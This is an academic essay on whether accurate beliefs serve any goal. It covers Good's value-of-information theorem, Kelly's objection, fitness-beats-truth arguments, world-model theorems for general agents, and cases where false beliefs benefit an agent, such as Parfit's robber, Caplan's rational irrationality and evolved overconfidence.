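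The theorem applies to an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by *conditionalization*, so her new confidence in a claim equals her old confidence in it given what she has just learned. Information is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities. Getting it must also not change the facts she is betting on. Information can harm an agent when others respond to what she knows, and Ahmed and Salow argue that it can even harm an agent acting alone if her observations are inexact.

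Good's proof makes no assumption about what the payoffs are, so the courier and the arsonist have the same reason to check the bridge. This is the best support instrumentalism offers for the belief half of the asymmetry claim, but it doesn't support the half about goals. Good assumed, and did not prove, that learning changes an agent's probabilities but not her utilities.

### Kelly's objection from indifference

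Good thought his theorem also covered evidence a person already has, because consulting it is like making another free observation. But looking is worth nothing to the agent in the last row of the table. If someone reliable tells her the bridge is open, does she have any reason to believe it?

Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that people can have reason to believe something even when believing it serves none of their goals. He says he does not care at all whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. His beliefs about these questions, true or false, would not affect any of his goals. But if he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have strong reason to believe it, just as he would if he had been looking for the answer. He also gives the example of a film he has not seen, whose ending he is trying not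 to find out. If someone tells him the ending, he has reason to believe it, even though he wanted to avoid having that belief.

If belief constitutively aims at truth, perhaps Kelly acquires the goal of being right about Russell just by having a belief about him. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), another handout from the Harvard course on epistemic normativity, gives Kelly's answer that the aim of a heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has that goal. The suggestion also doesn't cover someone who has the evidence but has not yet formed a belief. So proving that belief has a constitutive aim would not show that each believer has a goal that gives her reason to follow the evidence.

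In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard points out that instrumentalists often conflate two claims. The first concerns what the norms of belief require, and says that being rational in one's beliefs *is* taking the means to goals such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. The second concerns why those norms have authority, and says that people have reason to follow them because doing so serves their goals, including practical ones. Someone could accept either claim without the other. For instance, the norm might tell everyone to follow the evidence, while the reason to obey it is that doing so is useful.

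Kelly's examples count against both claims, but a defence of one may not help the other. Hilary Kornblith argues that people need true beliefs to compare the consequences of their choices, whatever they want. Even someone choosing between two toasters has to know what each would do for her. Mark Schroeder suggests that any false belief might eventually cause trouble, because beliefs are connected. A mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to others, one of which might stop Mary from getting new shoes. According to Côté-Bouchard, such arguments could at most support the claim about authority. They show that a true belief might serve Mary's practical goals, but the claim about what the norms require concerns only her goals of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods.

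They are weak even as a defence of the claim about authority. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the courier will ever face a bet about Russell's handedness like the one about the bridge. Learning the answer is then worth only five millionths to her, but Kelly's reason to believe that Russell was left-handed seems as strong as his evidence, which might be overwhelming.

Some instrumentalists answer that only the general policy of following evidence has to be useful, not each belief. This resembles rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by whether it follows rules that generally do the most good. This answer works well for agents who can't tell in advance which facts will matter, since sorting the useful evidence from the rest would take effort. But it is less convincing when an agent knows that a fact will never matter, because she could do equally well under a policy with an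 exception for such cases.

Brössel and colleagues defend a version of the claim about what the norms require. They compare evidence to a financial reason for buying a lottery ticket. There is such a reason if buying the ticket would increase the buyer's expected wealth, even if she doesn't care about money, but it is a reason *for her* only if she wants to be richer. Similarly, Kelly's evidence gives him a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, given the goal of having a true belief about it. If he lacks that goal, the belief is still rational in the sense that interests epistemologists, but he has no actual reason to hold it.

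Kelly objects that it sounds paradoxical to say "I have overwhelming evidence that p is true, but no reason to think that p is true." Brössel and colleagues reply that truth is the default goal of belief, so listeners assume that the speaker has that goal. Kelly would also say that a reason is not instrumental if it does not depend on a person's actual goals. Perhaps so, but the proposal separates two questions that his examples combine. The evidence about Russell's handedness supports the same answer whatever anyone wants, though whether it matters that Kelly gets the answer right may still depend on his goals.

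Other instrumentalists appeal to goals the believer does not have. Steglich-Petersen argues that evidence alone only permits a belief, and that a person ought to hold it only if she has a practical reason to find out about the matter. Someone might have such a reason to learn whether a lawn treatment harms the environment, even if he has never thought about the question. Steglich-Petersen accepts that ignoring evidence about a trivial matter is not a serious failing. Michelle Dyke instead appeals to the goals of the believer's social group, which may need its members to follow evidence even about things that don't interest them.

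Müller and Díaz tested ordinary people's judgments about such cases. In their first study, each participant read one of three stories. In one, a reliable friend tells Nancy that the official drink of Delaware is milk, which she has no desire to know. Participants generally agreed with Kelly that people like Nancy have reason to believe what they hear, but a significant number found it hard to accept the cases as he had set them up. This gives instrumentalists some reason to suspect that the intuition depends on a feeling that the information might be useful. Müller and Díaz also found that replies based on the goals a person *should* have were particularly good at explaining the participants' judgments. But they looked for correlations between judgments, and people who already think that Nancy ought to believe her friend may infer that she ought to care.

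### Accuracy as a goal in its own right

One could say that true beliefs are valuable in themselves, whether or not they have a practical use. Stephen Grimm argues that this view faces a dilemma. Suppose a man idly and carelessly counts the specks of dust on his desk and concludes that there are eighteen. If all true beliefs are valuable, then getting this number right is valuable, which Grimm finds "deeply implausible". If only true beliefs about interesting matters are valuable, it is hard to explain why we can still criticise the man's belief as unjustified. Grimm's solution is that everyone has a duty to preserve the information because other people might someday need it. The handout objects that by this reasoning nobody may crumple a scrap of paper, in case someone else needs a smooth one.

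Another problem with treating accuracy as an ordinary goal is that people normally make trade-offs to achieve their goals. A courier will deliver one parcel late if this lets her deliver ten others on time. Suppose a mapmaker offers her a perfect survey of the far bank of a river if she first lets a hypnotist convince her, falsely, that Mill Street is north of the river. She would gain hundreds of true beliefs in exchange for one false one. If accuracy were an ordinary goal, she would have the same sort of reason to form the false belief as to deliver one parcel late. But the offer is no evidence that Mill Street is north of the river.

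Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, shows that pursuing accuracy can conflict with following evidence even when only one belief is involved. A reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her confidence that she can do it. If she is certain of either success or failure, that outcome will happen and her belief will be perfectly accurate. If she is 50% confident, her belief will be somewhat inaccurate whatever happens. A student who pursued accuracy would therefore make herself certain of one outcome, and it would not matter which. Yet the teacher has given her no evidence for either, and Carr thinks she may reasonably remain 50% confident.

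One could say that it is sensible to *choose* the certainty, or the visit to the hypnotist, although the resulting belief is irrational. Carr reports that James M. Joyce has answered a related case this way. This answer seems right about the hypnotist, but anyone who gives it must concede that a belief's rationality depends on something other than how well the belief promotes accuracy.

The difficulty also affects attempts to derive the rules of evidence from the value of accuracy. Pettigrew describes a version of Good's theorem, due to Graham Oddie, in which gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs. Other philosophers have argued that conditionalization maximises expected accuracy. Carr replies that they calculate expected accuracy as though adopting a belief had no effect on the facts. This calculation gives the right answer about the handstand, but someone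 pursuing accuracy as an ordinary goal wouldn't calculate this way. She concludes that rational belief "aims to match the world, not to mold the world", and that the calculation needs some other justification. Kopec (2018), in *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality*, still holds that rational belief is a matter of serving various epistemic goals, and defends this view against a related objection by Selim Berker.

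Intrinsicalists can avoid these problems by saying that evidence gives reasons for particular beliefs, not reasons to bring about as many true beliefs as possible. The mapmaker's offer is then no reason to believe anything about Mill Street. But they then have to treat it as a basic fact that evidence gives reasons for belief.

Accepting such a fact makes it harder to defend the other half of the asymmetry claim. If evidence can give the arsonist reasons that do not depend on what he wants, perhaps morality can too, and one might be a reason to stop wanting fires. According to the handout, opponents of unconditional moral reasons often invoke instrumentalism to resist this comparison. The comparison does not show that such reasons exist for final goals, but an intrinsicalist can't rule them out just by saying that all reasons depend on what an agent wants.

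The two explanations also lead to different expectations about what an agent will believe. On the instrumentalist view, an agent with almost any goal should have accurate beliefs wherever accuracy affects its success. Instrumentalism is strictly a view about reasons, but it also suggests a cause, since an agent that is good at pursuing its goals will look for facts that help it achieve them. This cause is absent where accuracy makes no difference to success.

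Intrinsicalism, the view that accurate belief is valuable in itself, applies to every subject, including Russell's handedness and the dust on a desk. But it does not explain what would cause an agent to form accurate beliefs, because a reason to believe something has no effect on an agent that does not respond to reasons of that kind.

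## When selection for success produces an accurate world model

Natural selection and training could give accurate beliefs even to an agent that does not respond to reasons, because both keep what succeeds and discard what fails. But success depends on an agent's actions, which depend on its beliefs and desires together, so a false belief does no harm when a desire makes up for it.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known example in 1993. A prehistoric hominid called Paul meets a tiger and wants to pet it, but he believes that the way to pet a tiger is to run away from it, so he runs and survives. In another version, Paul wants a tiger to eat him, but whenever he sees one he thinks it probably won't, so he runs off to look for one that will. Plantinga used such cases to argue that if evolution is unguided, people have little reason to expect their beliefs to be reliable.

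Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in 2018. They described an agent by a *reward function*, which specifies how good each outcome is for it, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and may do this badly. A courier who delivers medicine all day may want to deliver it and plan well. She may instead want to prevent deliveries but always pick the worst way of doing so, or she may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations can predict the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest one does not help, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

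In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe how an agent's goal and environment relate to its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. Anyone who knows the environment and the goal can work out a good policy. Someone who knows the policy and either the environment or the goal can infer something about the other. Knowing only the policy is not enough to infer either, and Richens and colleagues point out that one might even assign beliefs and desires to an agent that acts at random.

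Paul's mistake would soon cause trouble if he had to deal with anything besides tigers. If he thinks running away from any animal brings him closer to it, he will also run from the deer he wants to eat. To avoid starving, he would need a strange desire about deer too, such as wanting to keep as far from them as possible. He would need other strange desires about water and his children. Errors and strange desires will hardly ever fit together like this by accident, so an agent that has to do many different things is more likely to need accurate beliefs.

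Variety cannot rule out the possibility that Paul's desires and his beliefs about how to reach things are all backwards. He would then behave just like a sensible hominid. But his beliefs probably would not be false. If Davidson was right that interpreters must assume people's beliefs are mostly true, we should say that Paul runs from tigers because he wants to get away from them.

### The case that fitness beats truth

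Some researchers think selection works against accurate perception. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) compares two strategies an animal could use to choose between things it knows only through its senses. With the "truth" strategy, the animal works out the most likely cause of each sensation and chooses the sensation whose most likely cause has the highest payoff. With the "fitness-only" strategy, it averages the payoffs of every possible cause of each sensation, weighted by probability, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

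In their example, an animal has to choose between two signals, each of which could come from any of three foods.

| Food | Share of all food | Payoff | Probability given signal 1 | Probability given signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |
| Average payoff | | | 5 | 6.6 |

An animal with the truth strategy takes signal 1 to mean food B and signal 2 to mean food C. It prefers B, so it chooses signal 1 and gets 5 on average. It never considers food A because A is not the most likely cause of either signal. An animal with the fitness-only strategy chooses signal 2 and gets 6.6 on average.

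The theorem generalises this example. Suppose an animal can have k sensations, and payoffs and prior probabilities can take any values. Then the probability that the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction is at least (k − 3)/(k − 1), which is 78% for ten sensations and 98% for 101. No strategy can beat choosing the highest average payoff, so the truth strategy can at best do equally well, when both strategies favour the same sensation. Prakash and colleagues calculate that this has a probability of 2/(k − 1), but their calculation treats the two choices as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs. For example, if each sensation had only one possible cause, the strategies would always agree, however many sensations there were.

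A more serious problem is that the winning animal also uses accurate beliefs. It has to know how probable each food is given each signal, and then maximises expected utility, like the agents in Good's theorem on free information. The animal with the truth strategy starts with the same probabilities but throws most of them away. Its loss therefore counts against acting on a single best guess, not against having accurate beliefs about what is likely.

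Prakash and colleagues could reply that the winner does not need to know anything about foods, because evolution could give it the average payoffs, 5 and 6.6. This is true as long as the payoffs stay the same. But if the animal falls ill, food B might become worth 30 to it instead of 4. Signal 1 would then be worth 23 on average and signal 2 only 11.8, so the animal should switch to signal 1. It can work this out if it knows how probable each food is given each signal, but not if it has only the two old averages. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. That comparison assumes that the fitness-only animal always has the new averages, and an accurate model of the world is one way to get them.

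*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives a different argument, about whether payoffs preserve the structure of the world. For example, amounts of oxygen have an order from small to large, but both too little and too much are fatal to humans. An animal that sensed only payoffs would have the same sensation in both cases. If ten amounts of something all have different payoffs, only one of the 3.6 million possible payoff rankings rises steadily with the amount. The paper proves that the proportion of payoff functions that preserve order approaches zero as the number of states and payoffs grows. It proves the same for three other structures, including one that animals need to perceive rotation, and concludes that natural selection almost surely makes perception of these structures inaccurate.

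A small proportion of all possible payoff functions could still be common in nature. The argument also covers only one organism, in one condition, doing one kind of thing. In the paper's own example, eucalyptus leaves are food for a hungry koala but worth nothing to a sated koala that wants to mate. The same koala will be in both conditions at different times and must use the same eyes in both.

### What a second task changes

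*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well each of the fifteen possible representations of a very small world could perform. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit could stand for whether a city's north bridge is open, and the second for whether its south bridge is. One task is to report the first digit, and another is to report the second. The table shows the best possible accuracy for four of the representations.

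| States the agent can tell apart | Bits of information | Accuracy on first digit | Accuracy on second digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0x from 1x | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| All except 00 from 10 | 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| All except 00 from 01 | 1.5 | 100% | 75% |
| All four | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The one-bit representation is perfect for an agent that only has to report on the north bridge, and it does better than a representation with more information of the wrong kind. This agrees with the case against accuracy. But the one-bit representation is no better than guessing for the south bridge, and an agent that has to get both digits right every time needs the full two bits. Those two bits also let it tell perfectly whether the digits differ. An agent selected for two tasks can therefore have the information it needs for a third task that it was not selected for.

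*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill et al., 2022) gives a biological example. Suppose a frog's eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only laid eggs, it could have one sensation for good water and another for bad. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to know whether water that is bad for eggs is too salty or not salty enough.

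Berke and colleagues tested this idea by simulating evolution. Their agents chose between eleven amounts of a resource but saw each amount only as red or green, and each agent had its own rule for which amounts looked red. Each task was a payoff function that gave the value of each amount, and the researchers excluded functions that only rose or only fell. An agent always knew which task it faced and could work out which colour was worth more, but it could not change how the amounts looked. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices each, then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with a small chance of mutation in each colour.

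The researchers counted a perceptual rule as accurate if it preserved order, so that every amount seen as red was larger than every amount seen as green, or every one was smaller. Only about 1% of the possible rules do this. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks. With one task, the most common rule at the end was accurate in 8% of the simulations. The share rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000.

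The variety of the tasks matters at least as much as their number. Accurate perception may have needed hundreds of tasks in these simulations because many of them were very similar. In further simulations with only two tasks, Berke and colleagues varied how much the payoff functions overlapped. Accurate perception won about 10% of the time when the two functions were almost identical, 91% of the time when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by only a tenth.

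The result depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If an apple could look different to someone who wanted to eat it than to someone who wanted to throw it, an agent could have a different inaccurate picture for each goal. Berke and colleagues think human perception does not work like this, though they acknowledge this is controversial. An agent that could perceive more dimensions than it had tasks could likewise use a different dimension for each task. The standard for accuracy in these simulations is also low, since an agent that only divides eleven amounts into "less" and "more" counts as accurate even though it cannot tell the smallest from the fifth.

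Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that the fitness-beats-truth theorem holds only for animals with very few choices of action. Animals that move must constantly choose between many possible movements, and Worden thinks they can do this well only with an accurate model of the space around them.

*Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a general result about agents that use one fixed representation for many tasks. A task assigns a value to each state of the world, which the agent must estimate from what it perceives. The distance between two states is the average squared difference between their values across the agent's tasks. In the example of the two bridges, if a task's value is the digit the agent must report, states 00 and 10 have the same value in the second task but differ by 1 in the first. Their distance is therefore 0 for an agent with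 only the second task and 1/2 for an agent that faces both equally often.

Dalla Riva proves that a representation allows perfect estimates if and only if it never merges two states whose distance is greater than zero. Adding a task never reduces the number of distinctions an agent needs. If the agent cannot represent them all, the best representation favours those that matter most to the agent's frequent or important tasks. Selection then tends towards the best representation that mutations can reach. The fitness-beats-truth result is the special case of a single task.

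This explains how both sides of the debate could get their results. It also makes more precise the functional account's prediction that beliefs will be accurate where accuracy helped. Selection preserves the distinctions that the agent's tasks require and may discard any others. Dalla Riva's requirement is stricter than what many real tasks require, though, because an agent that only has to choose the best action can merge states that differ in value if the same action is best in both.

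### The world-model theorem

In all these studies, researchers define accurate perception in advance and then ask whether selection favours it. Richens and colleagues start from success instead, and prove that an agent that performs well enough on enough tasks must contain an accurate model of its environment.

People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" for this. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller must respond to each state with a definite action. That action could be the same in every state, so a thermostat stuck on "off" would count as a model of the house.

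Their own theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. The agent sees the whole state of the environment and can get from any state to any other. When it takes action *a* in state *s*, there is a fixed probability P that the next state will be *s′*. An estimate of all these probabilities counts as a world model because it is enough to predict what would happen under any policy.

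The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the depot and then crossing the bridge, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

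In the proof, we infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that whenever the courier presses a button, a drawbridge comes down with probability P. We ask her to press it 100 times and let her choose between two goals, that the bridge comes down at most r times or that it comes down more than r times. She commits to one with her first move, turning left or right. If the bridge usually comes down, she should choose "more than 10" when r is 10, and probably "at most 95" when r is 95. We repeat this for every r to find where she switches. A perfect agent switches at the median number of times the bridge comes down, so if she switches at 70, P is about 0.7.

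An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.1, though, she can choose the less likely option only when the two are almost equally likely, no further apart than about 47% and 53%. Deeper goals allow more presses of the button, so the switching point gives a more precise estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

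The table gives the largest error this allows in four cases.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 1001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| 1001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 1001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

The third row is surprising. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must still have a fairly accurate model.

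Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that each failed completely at some goals, and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. They trained these agents on varying amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

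An imperfect agent can be ignorant of sufficiently rare events, as the last row of the table illustrates. If a bridge collapses once in a thousand crossings, the permitted error is larger than the probability of collapse, so even a very capable agent could treat a collapse as impossible.

The theorem also gives no useful bound for agents that look only one step ahead, and a second theorem shows that no other method could do better. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve its goal immediately. For example, a courier who wants to cross the river in one move will choose the north bridge whether the north and south bridges are open 60% and 40% of the time or 90% and 10%, so her choices do not reveal the probabilities.

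Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment's state and to agents that act partly at random. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. This makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two drawbridge options would always have at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the bridge. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

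Both theorems show that the agent's policy contains information about the environment. Richens and colleagues say they have shown neither what the agent knows nor that it uses this information to plan. So if a belief must guide action, as some accounts require, their result does not establish that the agent has accurate beliefs. An agent with completely inverted beliefs and desires would also pass the test, since the method uses the agent's behavior to recover how the environment really works. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model instead. This variant assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model, and therefore that it is really pursuing the goal it receives.

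The theorem avoids Plantinga's difficulty because it treats goals as inputs, and the agent has to be good at pursuing whichever one it receives. The theorem therefore implies nothing about which final goal an agent has, or whether it has one. The inputs also don't have to be final goals, since a single final goal can produce many different tasks. Someone who only ever wants to start fires still has to buy fuel, avoid the police and find a way home.

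### Models that are accurate only where it pays

An agent that cares about only some outcomes does not need a model that is accurate about everything. Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this precise in 2020 for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards. Such an agent can judge an action by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the states that might come next, usually counting later rewards slightly less. Given a set of policies and a set of ways of valuing states, two models are *value equivalent* if they give the same result for this calculation for every policy and valuation in those sets.

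Suppose a road leads half the time to a stop worth 10 and half the time to a stop worth nothing. A model on which it always leads to a third stop, worth 5, is false, but it predicts the same average value. If the firm then starts paying a bonus at the third stop, the two models predict different averages. Grimm and colleagues proved that as the sets of policies and values grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. Berke and colleagues found the same pattern with perception.

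In 2021, Grimm and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, that a model correctly predict the total reward each policy would earn. Even when the requirement covers every policy, many different models can meet it, and all of them are good enough to find the best policy. Grimm and colleagues related the idea to MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games with a model that learned to predict rewards, values and moves, but not what the board or screen would look like. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a world model as something that captures only the properties relevant to its purpose.

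A value-equivalent model can contain false claims as well as gaps. If the courier's map shows a canal at the end of an alley that actually ends in a wall, she will still avoid the alley, and her deliveries will not suffer. The mistake would matter only if she had a ladder and could climb the wall. Without one, her error is harmless, but some agents gain from a false belief.

This complicates the idea that a courier and an arsonist could share one map. Selection for success would make both accurate about the streets, but a courier rewarded only for deliveries could be wrong about which warehouses are timber, and the arsonist could be wrong about which doors have letterboxes.

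## Agents that gain from false beliefs or from not knowing

The courier's mistake about the canal is harmless because she would avoid the alley anyway. Other agents are better off with a false belief, or with no belief, than with the truth. These cases are consistent with Good's theorem that an ideal agent never expects to lose by looking at free information, because each violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Whether a more capable agent would benefit from the error depends largely on which assumption fails.

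### Irrationality as protection

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes a case he named after Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats. A man finds a robber in his house, who threatens to start killing the man's children unless he unlocks his safe. It would be irrational to ignore the threat, but giving in is also dangerous, since the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber has no reason to carry them out. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is in no state to call the police. Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational.

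The philosopher David Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition if having it is in our interests. Parfit replies with a version of the story in which the robber watches the man swallow the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does no good, since the robber already knows what state the man is in, yet on Gauthier's view it is rational. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational even though the acts that follow are irrational. Similarly, he holds that the advantages of having a belief are no evidence that it is true.

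Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that an agent's state of mind has no effect on the facts she is betting on. The robber decides what to do partly by looking at the man's state of mind, so the man's safety depends on how he seems to the robber. Parfit had made the same point about promises. It is useful to be trustworthy, but it would be even more useful to seem trustworthy and break promises whenever doing so was advantageous. Gauthier answered that people are too "translucent" to manage this.

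A man who could feign madness perfectly would not need the drug. A time lock that the robber could see would also make threats pointless, but it would leave a clear-headed witness whom the robber might still want to kill. None of these methods requires the man to believe anything false. The drug works because it stops him from responding to threats or using a telephone.

### The price of a comforting belief

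In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes people who gain from the false belief itself. In his view, people have preferences about what to believe, because some beliefs are more comforting, flattering or exciting than others. But errors can also harm the people who make them. Someone who thinks that oranges cost twice as much as they do will buy too few of them, whereas someone who thinks the earth began in 4004 BC will still get up, drive to work and have dinner. Caplan argues that people are more irrational when their errors harm them less, just as they buy more of a good when its price falls. He calls this *rational irrationality*, in which people actively avoid the truth, and distinguishes it from *rational ignorance*, in which they stop looking for the truth because looking is tiring.

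Caplan thinks that irrationality is cheapest in politics. Suppose policy A would be worth 10,000 dollars more to a voter than policy B, but she enjoys believing that B is better and votes for it in a referendum. Her mistake costs her 10,000 dollars only if her vote decides the result. If the chance of that is one in ten million, the expected cost is

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.001 dollars

or a tenth of a cent. If the belief gives her even a cent's worth of comfort, it is worth ten times what it costs her. Other people bear nearly all the cost of her mistake. If ten million people would each lose 10,000 dollars under policy B, her vote costs them 10,000 dollars between them on average.

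This seems to conflict with transparency, since nobody can knowingly settle a question on the grounds that one answer is more comforting. Caplan replies that the process is mostly tacit. People believe whatever feels best on subjects where mistakes do them little harm, and keep their rationality on "standby" in case a mistake becomes harmful. He thinks we can see this when someone makes a confident prediction and a listener offers to bet on it. The speaker remembers that she never looked into the matter, and usually becomes less sure. Similarly, Caplan's students get angry when he tells them that high wages cause unemployment, but none of them asks for a million dollars a year on a job application.

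His best example is Stalin, who let a quack named Trofim Lysenko take over Soviet biology because Lysenko's views suited Marxist doctrine. Some Marxists also objected to relativity and quantum mechanics on doctrinal grounds. But when Beria, the political leader of the Soviet atomic project, asked about these objections, the project's scientific leader said that without those theories there would be no bomb, and physicists kept their freedom. Stalin badly wanted the bomb and had already shown that he could tolerate famine, so errors in biology mattered little to him, although they were ruinous for other people.

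Each of these people may have known the truth all along, as Caplan admits about the students. It is also unclear how much people's irrationality depends on what they lose by it. Murphy (2016) argues in *The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality* that people still choose irrationality when they lose something by it, for example when they fail to vaccinate their children.

Good's theorem assumes that an agent's payoffs depend on her choice and on the facts. The voter's payoffs also depend on what she believes, so information can make her worse off by spoiling her comfort. She needs the error more than the man with the robber does, because her comfort comes from not having an accurate belief, so keeping one to herself wouldn't help.

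Greater capability would not remove her reason to hold the false belief, though it might help her notice when the belief was about to become expensive. Greater influence would matter more, because if she could choose the policy alone, believing in B would cost her the full 10,000 dollars. An agent with no preferences about its own beliefs would gain nothing from this kind of error, however little it cost.

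### Overconfidence and unequal costs

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, propose that natural selection could favour animals that believe they are stronger than they are. In their model, two animals come across a resource worth r. If only one claims it, it gets r. If both claim it, they fight and each lose c, and the stronger animal gets the resource. Each animal misjudges its opponent's strength by ε, and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it. It also adds a bias k to its estimate of its own strength, where k is zero for an unbiased animal and positive for an overconfident one. An animal claims the resource whenever it thinks it is the stronger one.

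Johnson and Fowler prove that if r/c is greater than 3/2, there is only one stable outcome, in which every animal overestimates its own strength by exactly ε. To see where 3/2 comes from, imagine an animal in such a population and consider only the contests that look close to it, in which the two animals seem to differ by less than ε before it adds its bias. In half of these, it has overestimated its opponent and is really the stronger. Its opponent then makes a claim only half the time, so claiming the resource is worth r − c/2 on average. In the other half, it is really the weaker, its opponent always makes a claim, and it loses c in the fight. On average, claiming the resource in a close contest is worth

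½(r − c/2) + ½(−c) = r/2 − 3c/4

which is positive if r/c is greater than 3/2. The overconfident animal makes a claim in all of these contests. An unbiased animal makes one only when it seems slightly stronger, and so gives up contests that would have been worth entering.

The result depends on the stakes. If r/c is below 1/3, a population of underconfident animals is stable. At intermediate values, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident animals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if the errors are small enough. Johnson and Fowler also simulated normally distributed errors. In those simulations, overconfidence evolved when r/c was above about 0.7 and underconfidence evolved when it was below that. An unbiased population was stable only exactly at the threshold. Larger errors led to larger biases in either direction.

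However, an animal that judged its strength accurately could also work out that close contests are worth entering. Johnson and Fowler show in a supplement that overconfident animals act as if they were making a calculation of this kind. Good's theorem assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but these animals follow a cruder rule of never risking a fight they expect to lose. Overconfidence compensates for the rule's faults. Johnson and Fowler suggest that evolution may have favoured overconfidence because the calculation is more demanding. That is a reason to expect overconfidence in animals with limited brains, but not in an agent that can easily do the calculation.

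McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, make a more general version of this criticism. *Error management theory* holds that when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than another, evolution favours a bias towards the less harmful one. Suppose an animal finds a mushroom that may be poisonous. If eating a poisonous mushroom is z times as bad as leaving a safe one, the animal should leave it whenever the probability that it is poisonous is above 1/(1 + z).

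| How many times worse it is to eat a poisonous mushroom (z) | Leave it if the chance of poison is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

With a z of 100, an animal that correctly thinks 2% of such mushrooms are poisonous should leave them all, even though 98% are safe. Its belief is accurate, though an observer might conclude that it greatly overestimates the danger. An animal that exaggerated how harmful the poison is could behave the same way. McKay and Efferson therefore say that biased behaviour is very weak evidence of biased belief. Biased beliefs would be an advantage only if something prevented the animal from having accurate ones and acting on them with suitable caution. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, likewise object that existing explanations of overconfidence give too little attention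 to the difference between biased beliefs and biased outcomes.

### A test for adaptive misbelief

An agent doesn't need false beliefs just because some errors are worse than others, but it might need them for another reason. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) look for false beliefs that evolution has favoured for their own sake. To qualify, a state must be a real belief rather than just a cautious policy, and it must come from a system working as it evolved to work, not from a breakdown. The belief itself must also have helped, rather than being a tolerable side effect of a useful system. For example, a smoke detector that is prone to false alarms may be better than one that sometimes misses fires, but nobody benefits from the false alarms themselves.

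Most proposed examples of false beliefs that evolved because they are useful turn out to be something else. An animal that avoids harmless mushrooms is following a cautious policy, and need not believe that they are poisonous. A visitor who trembles on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon does not really believe that she will fall. A patient who recovers after taking a sugar pill does have a false belief, but McKay and Dennett think it is a side effect. Following Nicholas Humphrey, they suggest that the body saves its resources until it detects signs of help, such as a doctor with medicine. Those signs were mostly reliable in the past, and a sugar pill triggers the same response without any real medicine, much as saccharine tastes sweet without any sugar.

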